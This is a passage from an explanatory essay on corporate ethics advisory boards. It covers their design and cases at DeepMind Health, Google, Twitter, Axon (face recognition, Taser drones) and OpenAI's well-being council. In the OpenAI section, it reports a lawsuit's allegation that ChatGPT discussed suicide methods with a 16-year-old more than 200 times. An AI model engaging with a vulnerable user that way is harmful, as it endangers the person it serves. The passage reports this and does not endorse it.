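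Employees can also bring concerns to a board. Schuett and colleagues propose that a board could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers if staff trust it and at least one member has relevant experience. An engineer could then tell the advisers about a launch that managers had not referred to them. They acknowledge that the proposal is delicate, because a board that mishandles a complaint could expose the person who made it.

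A duty to consult the board "before launch" achieves little on its own, because a company can meet it by consulting the board the evening before. By then the company has usually spent the money, and not launching would be expensive and embarrassing. If only the company can call meetings, members who learn about a dangerous product from the news also have to wait for the company to call one.

Late review can also make a product less safe than it would be without a board. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do it. When the board has time only for a quick check, both groups can miss a problem because each believes the other has looked for it.

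### What members see, how they vote and what they can publish

Outside advisers rely mainly on public information and what the company gives them. Schuett and colleagues point out that the company may withhold material, deliver it late or hide the important part in a long document, and that this need not be deliberate. A product manager who believes in a product will naturally choose flattering examples. They advise boards to compare several sources, including employees and the company's internal auditors. Whistleblowers' accounts also need checking because they may be too negative.

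Voting rules can prevent a board from objecting to a launch even when most of its members want to. If a board of eleven needs two-thirds of all its members to object, it needs eight votes. When three members miss the meeting, the other eight must be unanimous. If the rule were a simple majority of those present, five votes would be enough. A high threshold favours the company if a launch goes ahead unless the board objects, but favours caution if the launch needs the board's approval. The threshold would matter less for a board that only advises if members could publish minority opinions.

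Google planned to publish a report summarising its council's discussions, and encouraged members to share "generalizable learnings" from their work. If seven of the eight members had opposed a product, Google could still have reported only that members expressed a range of views. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes a better plan from the news site Vox, in which the board publishes specific recommendations and Google has to tell the public whether it followed them, and why. This would make it much easier to judge whether a board had influenced anything.

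The usual argument against giving a board the right to publish is that managers will show it less. This objection is serious, particularly when the material includes trade secrets or a security flaw that attackers could use. A board could agree to leave out such details or to give the company a few weeks to respond before publication. But if the company can postpone publication indefinitely, it effectively has a veto.

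After Google closed its advisory board, Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness argued that such a group needs the authority to say no to projects. Schuett and colleagues agree that binding decisions would probably make a board more effective, and expect many companies to oppose them for that reason. They also describe a compromise in which the company's directors can override the board only with the same majority that the board achieved. If eight of ten advisers opposed a launch, four-fifths of the directors would have to vote for it. The directors could still go ahead, but only deliberately and on the record. When a board's role is purely advisory, a manager can acknowledge its advice without anyone in authority having to decide whether to follow it.

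Binding power does not make up for the other weaknesses, because a board cannot veto a product that nobody shows it.

### One feature before two boards

An invented example shows how timing, information and publication interact. A company wants to give its talking toy a memory, so that the toy can bring up things a child told it days earlier. The toy repeated one child's secrets to a sibling 40 times in 1,000 test conversations. The launch date is 1 October.

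In one version, the company consults its board on 29 September. The members have signed non-disclosure agreements, and they receive twelve slides about "personalised play" with no test results. One of them asks whether the toy can keep a secret, and a manager replies that testing went well. The company has already advertised the toy's memory on its boxes and on television, and removing it would cost $5 million. The board recommends a delay. The company launches on time and tells reporters that it consulted independent experts.

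In the other version, the company's rules require it to refer any feature that records children to the board during the design stage. The board receives the memory feature and the test transcripts in April. The members find the 40 failures and recommend a separate memory for each child, which would cost $200,000 at that stage. They can publish their advice in June, whatever the company decides. Managers expect that ignoring a public warning would cost $1.5 million in sales, so they pay for the change.

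Giving the September board a right to publish would not have been enough, because $1.5 million is less than $5 million. Without that right, the April board would also have failed if the managers cared only about cost, because ignoring its advice would have saved $200,000. Without the transcripts, its members would not have known about the failures and could have published only a vague worry about privacy. Real managers are often more open to persuasion than these, so a weaker board will sometimes succeed, but the stronger board does not depend on the managers being reasonable.

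### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind Health came unusually close to matching the April board on access and publication. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, founded the unit in February 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff on their phones when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury. Streams did not use AI at the time, though DeepMind expected later versions might.

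The unit announced its panel of outside reviewers when it launched, two months before *New Scientist* criticised its use of patient records. By these dates, the panel was not a response to that criticism. But Science Media Centre dates the invitations to join to June 2016. If that is right, the company promised the panel before the criticism and filled it afterwards.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, personally chose all nine members of the panel that reviewed DeepMind Health. He wanted angry, critical people who could "yell at us". The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described terms that few companies would accept. The reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak freely to the press. They set their own agenda and hired their own experts with a £50,000 budget from the company, which agreed to pay more when they spent £59,315. They only had to publish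 an annual report.

The reviewers used this freedom to send a security firm into DeepMind's data centre and publish its findings. The firm found ten minor vulnerabilities and one of medium severity. DeepMind Health promised to address all eleven, although it argued that the medium one posed no material risk. The reviewers also commissioned a legal opinion, a study of how easily clinicians could use Streams, and assessments of its medical value. Combining access with a right to publish caused no obvious difficulty here. It probably helped that the founder was enthusiastic and that the security findings were mostly flattering.

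The decision that caused the most trouble predated the panel. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London transferred identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to DeepMind so that it could test Streams. After the *New Scientist* article, the hospital and DeepMind replaced their original agreement with a much fuller one in November 2016. The reviewers may have pressed for this privately, but they did not claim credit for it, and regulators were also investigating by then. The reviewers' lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. None of the nine reviewers was a data protection specialist, as Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, pointed out to Quartz.

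The reviewers' effect on the app is easier to trace because they published their recommendations in July 2017 and revisited them a year later.

| Recommendation in 2017 | Position in June 2018 |
|---|---|
| Warn users when the phone loses its signal | DeepMind Health had developed a warning |
| Improve the button asking "Will you see this person" | It had replaced the yes-or-no answer, which experts considered ambiguous, with three options |
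| Let staff filter and sort their patients | It had changed some of the filters |
| Stop staff from being overwhelmed by alerts | It had begun work on letting them subscribe to particular alerts |
| Consider infection risks from phones on wards | It had left the matter to hospitals |

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) also found a "radical transformation" in how the unit involved patients and the public. In *Independent Reviewers* (2017), its reply to the panel's first report, DeepMind Health credited the reviewers' earlier comments with prompting it to meet many of the medical royal colleges. In this case, private advice had an effect before anybody published it.

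The case that the panel influenced Streams is fairly good. The advice came before the changes to the app, the company replied to the report in writing, and the changes match specific recommendations. The main competing explanation is DeepMind Health's own testing, in which more than a hundred doctors and nurses tried new versions of the app. Some of them would surely have noticed a missing signal warning eventually. The reviewers probably led the company to make several improvements sooner, and may have been the sole cause of one or two. On the scale of effects, these changes count as added safeguards. They matter in a hospital because a nurse who doesn't know that the phone is offline may miss a patient in danger. Neither report contains any sign that the panel delayed, restricted or cancelled a product.

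The company did not accept all of the reviewers' suggestions. When they asked it to consider how managers or courts might use the app's records of what staff did, it replied that other hospital systems already recorded the times of such actions. It did agree to pay the reviewers and accepted their proposal to extend their terms from one year to three.

### The power to abolish

In their second report, the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told it to break its promises. They also wondered whether a new chief executive could abandon commitments that went beyond the law, and asked, "could this all be ended?" They urged the unit to find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

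In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) promised more user testing, continued publication of hospital contracts and further work on a business model, but did not mention separation from Alphabet. Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google. The panel ended with the move, on the grounds that a body set up for a British unit did not suit a global business. The reviewers had identified the danger and published their warning, but they had no power to act on it. Their new three-year terms did not prevent the panel's closure.

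When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly secured an agreement that an ethics board would oversee the use of their technology. Years later, neither company had named the board's members or published any of its decisions. Outsiders cannot tell how much useful work the board did, whether it ever objected to anything, or whether an objection changed a release.

Twitter abolished its board more abruptly. The company set up its Trust and Safety Council in 2016, and by 2022 about a hundred outside organisations and experts were advising Twitter on problems such as harassment and child abuse. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and three members resigned in early December, warning that users' safety was declining. On 12 December Twitter dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before members expected to meet company representatives.

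How much outside influence was lost when Musk abolished Twitter's council depends on how much the council had been changing the company's decisions. Twitter had consulted it on safety rules and features for years, but there is little public evidence of which ones would have been different without it. Some members had complained in 2019 that the company was neglecting them. If they were right, the council had lost much of its influence before Musk took over. DeepMind Health's panel was smaller and shorter-lived, but its loss is easier to assess because it produced two detailed reports.

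A company could make its advisory board harder to abolish. Schuett and colleagues describe boards that are separate legal entities with a contract, which makes them more independent than a committee the company can disband at will. The contract could require the company to give a year's notice before closing the board, pay for that year in advance, and publish the board's final report. A new owner could still break the contract and pay damages, but the members would have the time and money to finish reviewing any imminent launch, and the public would learn what they thought of it. Google's advisers had no such protection, and the company ended their council with a three-sentence note at the top of the post that had announced it.

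## Axon's ethics board: advice taken, advice refused and resignation

Unlike Google's council, Axon's ethics board questioned engineers about unfinished products and published some of its advice, starting in 2018. Axon sometimes followed that advice. In June 2022, nine of the board's twelve members resigned over the company's plan to put drones armed with Tasers in schools.

### What Axon sells, and who objected

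Axon, called Taser International until 2017, makes a stun weapon that about 94 per cent of American police agencies use. It is also the country's largest producer of body cameras and runs an online service for managing police evidence (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, *Axon's Project ION*, 2023). As cameras got cheaper, the company turned to software subscriptions for revenue. NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) pointed out that real-time face recognition could help sell those subscriptions.

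Axon announced its AI ethics board in April 2018, and civil rights groups immediately sent the new members an open letter. EFF (2018), a digital rights organisation, signed it with about 40 others, including the NAACP and the ACLU. They argued that body cameras, which should make policing more transparent, were becoming surveillance tools concentrated in heavily policed neighbourhoods. They wanted the board to declare real-time face recognition on those cameras unethical regardless of safeguards, because the software would sometimes mistake an innocent person for a suspect. Such a mistake could be fatal, they said, and the errors would fall mostly on particular groups of people. They also asked for contracts that would let Axon take a product back from a police force that abused it.

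Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, told NPR that he agreed "philosophically" with the concerns but thought it counterproductive to say that nobody should ever develop a technology. The board's eventual position was closer to Smith's than to the letter's. It objected to face recognition as it stood in 2019 but left open whether a better version might be acceptable, which made it easier for Axon to return to the idea six years later.

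### How the board worked

Axon chose the board's first members, who then suggested others. By mid-2019 it had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and people from policing. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice campaigners Axon invited had declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, chaired the board. He also directed the Policing Project, a university centre that organised the board's meetings and helped write its reports.

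*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), which covers the board's first year, describes unusually good access. Smith regularly attended the two-day meetings, so objections reached the person who could act on them. Axon promised in writing to discuss ethically risky products with the members before launching them, and the members recorded no case of it refusing them information. The early meetings were less productive because Axon's presentations took up so much time, and in one case the members learned about a product shortly before they had to discuss it. Axon responded by sending briefings in advance and scheduling meetings to fit its development timetable.

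The non-disclosure agreements let members talk about a technology once Axon had made it public, but required them to keep the information confidential if Axon never brought it to production. This protected trade secrets, and it also meant that members who talked Axon out of a product early could not tell anyone. Members wrote in 2019 that their deliberations appeared to have changed which products Axon developed, but they gave few examples.

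### The decisions the members claimed

The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists three decisions by Axon as evidence of the members' influence: keeping face recognition off its products, withdrawing a new software tool that collected data from social media websites, and promoting legislation to control licence plate readers.

The social media tool could be the most impressive of these examples, because Axon apparently had a product and gave it up. But the statement does not name the tool or say when or why Axon withdrew it. Without a date, readers cannot even check whether the board objected before the withdrawal. The claim is plausible, since nine people with professional reputations signed the statement and Axon could have contradicted them, but it comes from only one side.

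Licence plate readers photograph passing cars and can be used to track where people go. The ALI Adviser's *As Axon Eyes Entry into ALPR Market* records that the board published a report on them in October 2019, as Axon prepared to enter the market, and called for industry-wide regulation. Axon eventually agreed to change how it deployed the readers, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. Whether that change was an added safeguard or a restriction depends on details that are not public. Supporting legislation was a smaller sacrifice for Axon than staying out of the market would have been, because a law would also bind its competitors.

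### Face recognition in 2019

There is much more evidence about face recognition. The board distinguished face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify somebody, from face detection, which only finds faces in a picture. It limited its objections to matching and supported detection, because police need to use it to blur bystanders before they release footage.

The members spent months learning about the technology and sent Axon's engineers detailed questions. They then discussed three fairly uncontroversial uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. Each was harder to get right than it first seemed. For example, most people on a list of open warrants would be wanted for minor offences, and a disproportionate number would be from minorities. The members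 concluded that face matching performed poorly under real conditions and worse on people of colour, women and the young. They said Axon should not deploy it until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across demographic groups. Even then, they said, Axon would need to reconsider whether using it was ethical.

The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching products, whether for body cameras or for its evidence service. Smith made a narrower commitment, saying that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). This left Axon free to continue researching the products, and he did not mention the evidence service. Vice's *Police Body Cam Company Says it Won’t Use Facial Recognition (For Now)* noted at the time that the ban was not permanent. The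 Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* nevertheless states that Axon agreed not to proceed with developing the products, given the current state of the technology.

It is unclear how much of this decision was due to the board. The objection came before the announcement, and Smith certainly knew about it. But he had already told investors in August 2018, ten months before the report, that face recognition was not accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. The board had met once by then, in April. Smith could have learned of the problem from its members, his engineers or the newspapers.

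Several other pressures favoured the same decision. Smith cited "technological limitations" as well as ethics, and the board noted that a camera's battery could not support continuous face scanning for a whole shift. Axon had told the members that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using face surveillance in May 2019, and Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, were moving towards similar bans, as EFF noted. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, also kept live face recognition off its body cameras, though it is unclear when it decided to.

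But Axon had a commercial reason to want face recognition, and in 2017 it had applied for a patent on analysing body-camera video in real time. Smith had also said that Axon would consider selling face recognition once concerns about accuracy and privacy had eased, according to Biometric Update's *Axon files facial biometric software patents for police body and vehicle cameras*. Axon therefore wanted to keep the option but was probably not about to launch anything in 2019, so the board is unlikely to have stopped a launch. It more likely turned a remark to investors into a public position with stated reasons, which made it more awkward for Axon to change its mind.

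That position lasted almost six and a half years, until a trial in Canada in December 2025. It therefore counts as a delay on the scale of effects, although many people took it for a cancellation at the time.

### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. A serious argument for it was that a drone could carry the Taser close enough to an armed person without putting an officer in danger. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers further away often use guns, and American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year.

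The members considered the idea for more than a year. They quickly rejected some uses, such as controlling crowds at protests, and concentrated on the one they found most persuasive: using the drone instead of a gun when getting close would endanger an officer. They then designed the most careful trial they could think of. A person would always control the weapon, and it would not fire until a supervisor confirmed that firing was lawful. The public would be able to see video of each use. Police would need legislators' permission before using the drone, and Axon would be able to disable it if a force misused it.

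Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence, which found mixed results. In Chicago, officers who received Tasers used force 10 per cent more often overall and did not use their guns any less, although incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts when some of them carried Tasers, but the more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first.

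In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against this limited trial, even if Axon adopted every safeguard. Some members worried that officers would find it easier to use force on a figure on a screen. Friedman told The Record that the United States has 18,000 law enforcement agencies of very uneven quality, and that the majority could not trust all of them with the product. According to *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us*, Smith later pointed out that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the proposal.

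Less than three weeks later, before the members had explained their reasons to Axon, the company announced a different plan. A gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, while police waited more than an hour to confront him. On 2 June Smith said Axon had begun developing drones that schools could install in their ceilings. A teacher would press a panic button, and a trained pilot elsewhere would fly the drone at the attacker and fire up to four Taser darts (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). The plan also involved live surveillance cameras, which the board had warned against for years.

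Axon had not asked the board about using the drones in schools. Friedman "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the members, and he doubted that it would work. School attackers often shut themselves in classrooms, and Axon proposed cutting holes in the doors for the drones. Smith told the Associated Press that the police response at Uvalde had left him "catastrophically disappointed" and that he wanted a public discussion. Friedman replied that Axon could not have produced the drone for a couple of years, so it had time to talk to its advisers first.

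Nine members announced their resignation on Monday 6 June. The Associated Press' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* dates Axon's pause of the project to the same day, while Barrett dates it to the Sunday. Whichever date is right, Smith knew about the resignations when he issued his statement about the pause, because it expressed regret that some advisers had "chosen to withdraw".

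That is good evidence that the resignations contributed to the pause, but they were not the only pressure. Members had criticised the plan publicly as soon as Axon announced it, and EFF had encouraged people to challenge Smith in a question session on Reddit. Axon also had no sales to lose by pausing. Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product" in a statement that Police Magazine quoted. The public reaction might have been enough to make him retreat, although much of it drew on the fact that Axon's own advisers objected.

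The members had accepted from the start that they could only advise. Axon had rejected their advice before, and they had drafted safeguards in case it went ahead with the narrow trial despite their vote. But they found it intolerable that Axon had bypassed them. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser and one of the four who voted for the trial, also resigned. She told The Record that the school plan seemed "fanciful".

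Smith argued against giving such a board more power. If it could govern the company, he said, Axon would have to choose members with more "pro-public safety views", which would defeat the board's purpose. He is probably right that companies would pick less critical advisers if the advice were binding. But that is at least as much a reason to have someone other than the company choose the members, as Schuett and colleagues proposed, as it is a reason to keep boards weak.

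### Why resignation works only once

A company usually weighs its advisers' objections against sales forecasts and engineers' opinions in private meetings. A mass resignation makes the objection public. Reporters get names, a date and a simple story, and customers and legislators who would never read a report on drone safeguards learn that the company's own experts have lost faith in it. The members' sincerity is easier to believe because they are giving up money and access. The company also loses the reassurance it got from having them on the board.

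The threat of resignation can influence a company before anybody leaves. In a hypothetical example, losing its board would cost a company $3 million in sales and goodwill. The company would drop a product worth $2 million to keep the members, but not one worth $5 million. If it thought there was only a one-in-three chance that they would resign, its expected loss would be $1 million, and it would keep either product. Smith may have underestimated the risk of resignation because the members had stayed through earlier disagreements.

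Once board members resign, they can no longer use the threat of resignation, and they stop hearing about new products. The company can return to the product they resigned over when the publicity fades. A replacement board could make the same threat, but the company chooses its members and now knows what kind of person resigns. Advisers therefore have a reason to stay through ordinary defeats, as Axon's did, but if they always stay, their threat to resign stops being credible.

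Axon's advisers were still bound by their non-disclosure agreements after they resigned. In January 2023 they and the Policing Project published the advisers' account of the drone dispute, using only product information that Axon had already made public. If Smith had not announced the school drone, the advisers could have resigned but would have struggled to explain why.

### After the resignations

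Smith had put the police and school versions of the drone on hold. Seven months later, he announced partnerships with several drone companies at an Axon conference in Las Vegas, the same week the former members' report was due. Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were a long way off, but Smith was still discussing the idea with teachers and school boards.

By then Axon had replaced its advisers. In September 2022 it introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, who advise on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice-president led it. *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, a 2023 investigation by The Markup, found no public reports by the council and no copy of its operating principles, and Axon would not let The Markup interview its members. The old board's reports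 had disappeared from Axon's website, though the Policing Project still publishes them. The new council may give excellent advice in private, but outsiders have much less chance of finding out whether Axon follows it than they had with the old board.

Some shareholders also objected. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes alternatives to violence, submitted a proposal asking Axon to stop developing the drones. It complained that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council and that the plan exposed the company to lawsuits. Axon replied that police could have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in an estimated 57 per cent of fatal shootings, but did not share the analysis behind this figure when The Markup asked. A shareholder proposal lets critics raise the matter without relying on any adviser's goodwill, but the foundation did not get Axon to abandon the idea. In July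 2023 the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which carry a device as loud as a rifle to distract people.

In April 2023 Axon wrote that it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in September it told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone, though it had nothing on sale. Its purchase of a drone company does not prove that it intends to arm its drones, since police also use unarmed ones. The resignations seem to have delayed the product, perhaps by very little, and may have made schools a lower sales priority, because Axon now said that interest was highest elsewhere in public safety.

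### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon's body cameras. Up to 50 officers wore them, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Whenever an officer started recording, the software compared passing faces with police mugshots. Officers received no alerts during the test, and trained colleagues checked the possible matches later. The Associated Press's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reported that one watch list held 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and another held 724 people wanted for serious crimes.

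Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argued for resuming because the technology had become "significantly more accurate", rules for overseeing it were clearer, and police wanted it. He cited a survey in which 78 per cent of American adults thought it could help to find missing people. He added that airports and phones already used it, so the remaining question was how to use it well. He described the trial as research. He promised that a person would check every match and that Axon would set the software to miss some wanted people rather than misidentify innocent ones.

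Smith also wrote that Axon had "never stopped working" on the technology after 2019. This is consistent with what he promised then, but not with the broader commitment the board had asked for. In 2019 he described his decision as consistent with the board's recommendation, but in his 2025 post he attributed the pause to Axon's own caution and did not mention the board.

The board had left behind published conditions, so it is possible to compare them with the trial.

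| What the board wanted in 2019 | What happened in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy under real conditions | Smith said accuracy had improved, but Axon had not disclosed its evaluations |
| Equal performance across races and other groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle could reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin |
| Limits built into the product, so that police could not adapt it freely | Axon set rules for matching, but each police force would choose its own watch list |
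| An open, democratic decision before any place adopts it | The police commission had reviewed the plan in September, and the police announced it the day before it began |

Axon defends the Edmonton test as a trial rather than a launch. This is reasonable, because laboratory tests cannot show how well a camera works on patrol in an Edmonton winter. A trial in which officers receive no alerts is one of the safer ways to find out, although the police ran this one only in daylight. The board had planned its own drone review around a hypothetical trial, and Friedman told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea", but he complained that the Edmonton trial lacked transparency and outside scrutiny. Axon said it had drawn on insights from its new council but published none of the council's advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members supported the trial, asked for changes or opposed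 it.

The trial's results are still largely unknown. A "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January to make up for it, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In April 2026 the head of the police commission still expected a report from the force before any further step. No public figures showed how often the cameras had picked out the wrong person or whether the mistakes fell more heavily on some groups.

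In October 2026 Axon announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and a battery that lasts 20 per cent longer. The announcement (Axon, 2026) mentions scanning driving licences and detecting confrontations, but not recognising faces. It lists drones, robots and Tasers among the company's products without mentioning a drone that carries a Taser. Neither technology appears to have become an ordinary Axon product, but the company has not ruled out either. The new camera also weakens one of the practical obstacles of 2019, so if the pause on face recognition depended partly on hardware, each new model makes it easier to end.

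### Advice and law

The resigning members thought their work had also been useful outside Axon. They wrote that seeing products early had given them "the ability to inform the public and policymakers". The board's reports explained technical problems that few legislators would have had time to study. Both reports from 2019 called for regulation, which critics often fear corporate ethics boards will help companies avoid.

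It is harder to show that the board changed any law. Its members did not name one, and San Francisco passed its ban a month before they published anything. Their non-disclosure agreements also stopped them from warning legislators about products before Axon revealed them, when a warning would have been most useful.

Two people who had worked on the board were less hopeful. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project, found it "very problematic" that the public relies on companies to set up boards to deal with the harms of their own products. Axon's record supports them. The company wrote its own promise on face recognition, decided when the conditions had changed, and replaced the advisers who might have disagreed, whereas a statute would at least have required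 it to persuade someone else.

But Alberta's privacy law did not prevent the Edmonton trial. The province requires public bodies to assess the privacy risks of such projects. The police sent their assessment to the province's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, on 2 December, the day before the trial started. McLeod said they should have waited for a response because the law has "no exception" for pilots. The police replied that the regulations required them to submit an assessment, and said nothing about waiting, as Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which the head of the police commission disputed. McLeod's office was still reviewing the project in mid-April 2026, more than three months after the trial was due to end, according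 to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

If the police have read the regulations correctly, the commissioner was in much the same position as an adviser whom a company consults the evening before a launch. The kind of backstop Calo wants would have to forbid a use until a regulator or legislature had approved it. The European Union comes closer, banning police from using live face recognition in public, with exceptions for serious crimes such as kidnapping and terrorism. Axon's former advisers had included a similar rule in their drone safeguards, which would have required a police force to get legislators' permission before flying one. That rule would have bound Axon's customers even after the board had gone, but only if a legislature had enacted it.

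## OpenAI's well-being council and the shelved adult mode

OpenAI's well-being council had more warning than Axon's advisers, who had almost no time to argue against the school drone before the company announced it. OpenAI briefed the council on a planned erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT in January 2026, while engineers were still building it, and every member objected. The company had already told them it intended to go ahead. It shelved the feature in late March, but by then it also faced pressure from staff and investors, and its engineers were having difficulties with the feature.

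### How the council came about

OpenAI says it first consulted many of the future members informally "earlier" in 2025, while it was developing parental controls for ChatGPT, but gives no exact date. On 4 August it announced that it was putting together an advisory group of specialists in mental health, youth development and how people use computers. On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. The family alleges that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web.

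OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a post from the week of the lawsuit, mentioned the advisory group again. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, gave the group its current name and set out a 120-day programme of safety work. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. OpenAI announced the group's members on 14 October.

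OpenAI first sought advice before the lawsuit, but the lawsuit may explain why an informal group became a named council with a public list of members. OpenAI wrote that it had "broadened" its search as it formalised the group, and most of that work seems to have happened after the lawsuit. But the company had publicly committed to some kind of advisory group before the Raines sued, so it would probably have set one up anyway, perhaps later and with less publicity.

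OpenAI also faced pressure before anyone went to court. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes executives receiving emails in March 2025 from users who had had strange, revelatory conversations with the chatbot. That month, a study by OpenAI and MIT also reported troubling findings about heavy users. The emails and findings could have prompted the informal consultations if those started after March, but if they started in January, OpenAI was seeking advice before it knew how bad the problem was.

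The same account shows how good advice could stall inside the company. The study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to three employees, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. By late August, ChatGPT was giving the nudges. The researchers worked at the company and had a proposal and evidence, but they still needed bad news from outside to get a fairly minor feature adopted. Outside advisers who met the product teams occasionally could expect at least as much difficulty.

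### Who sat on it, and on what terms

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* says the council originally had eight members. Most were academics who study technology and mental health at universities including Harvard, Georgia Tech, Northwestern, Stanford and Oxford. The others included a paediatrician by training who had led a Californian health foundation, and the chief scientist of a nonprofit that studies AI and children.

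OpenAI promised the members regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. It held the first session in person the week before the announcement. The announcement did not list products that OpenAI had to show the council, give members the right to publish their advice, or require OpenAI to reply to it. OpenAI kept the final decisions for itself, writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The council is separate from the safety committee of OpenAI's directors.

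One criticism of the council was that it had no specialist in suicide prevention, although the best-known lawsuit against OpenAI was about a suicide. The six biographies that remain on OpenAI's page cover child development, social media, public health, digital games for mental health and the treatment of depression and anxiety, but none mentions suicide prevention. The omission matters because teenagers talk to chatbots about suicide, as The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* points out.

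OpenAI's announcement contains a partial, indirect answer to this criticism. The company also works with a network of more than 250 physicians, and a smaller group within it, including psychiatrists and people who work in crisis intervention, tests how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. Those clinicians may well be better placed than a council to correct a dangerous reply, but testing replies differs from advising on whether to launch a product, and it is unclear whether OpenAI asked any of them about adult mode. A council member did raise the risk of suicide, but a specialist might have been able to tell the company how large that risk was.

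### The changes OpenAI credits to its advisers

OpenAI has credited its advisers with three fairly small effects. They helped it decide which parental controls to build first. They influenced the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. They also worked on a "trusted contact" feature, which lets an adult user name someone for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems to need support.

OpenAI is the only source for the first effect. The parental controls it planned in September 2025 let parents link their account to their teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive a notice if the system detects acute distress. Rules on how ChatGPT should talk to teenagers were on by default. A child psychologist could easily have given useful advice on which of these to build first, but OpenAI has not published an earlier plan that would show what changed.

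The company is also the main source for the second change, to the wording of alerts to parents. This wording matters more than most because a clumsy alert could lead a frightened parent to make the situation worse. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI*, the notes of an April 2026 meeting between two OpenAI representatives and European online safety organisations, gives a little support. It describes the company's experts as still working on how to notify parents. This suggests that the advisers had a continuing part in a live product, although the notes presumably reflect what OpenAI's representatives told the meeting.

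The timing of both effects makes them hard to attribute to the council. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and the council first met in October. The company wrote that it had consulted "individual members" about the controls. Those members may have changed the product, but they would have done so as separate consultants, and OpenAI could have kept consulting them without creating a council.

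OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits the council and the physician network jointly for the trusted contact feature. This idea also predated the council's first meeting. In late August 2025, OpenAI listed connections to trusted contacts among its four areas of work on users in crisis. The advisers could have suggested the feature during the informal consultations, or refined a plan that engineers already had. It was still due "soon" when OpenAI's representatives met the European organisations in April.

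All three effects are changed wording or added safeguards, the lowest levels of the scale for judging boards, and none required OpenAI to give up a product it wanted to sell. They are believable partly because they are so modest, since a company inventing influence for its advisers would probably have claimed more.

### The adult mode dispute

On 14 October 2025, the day OpenAI introduced its well-being council, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the company would allow erotica for verified adults. He wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax most restrictions, according to Futurism's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's Adult Mode*.

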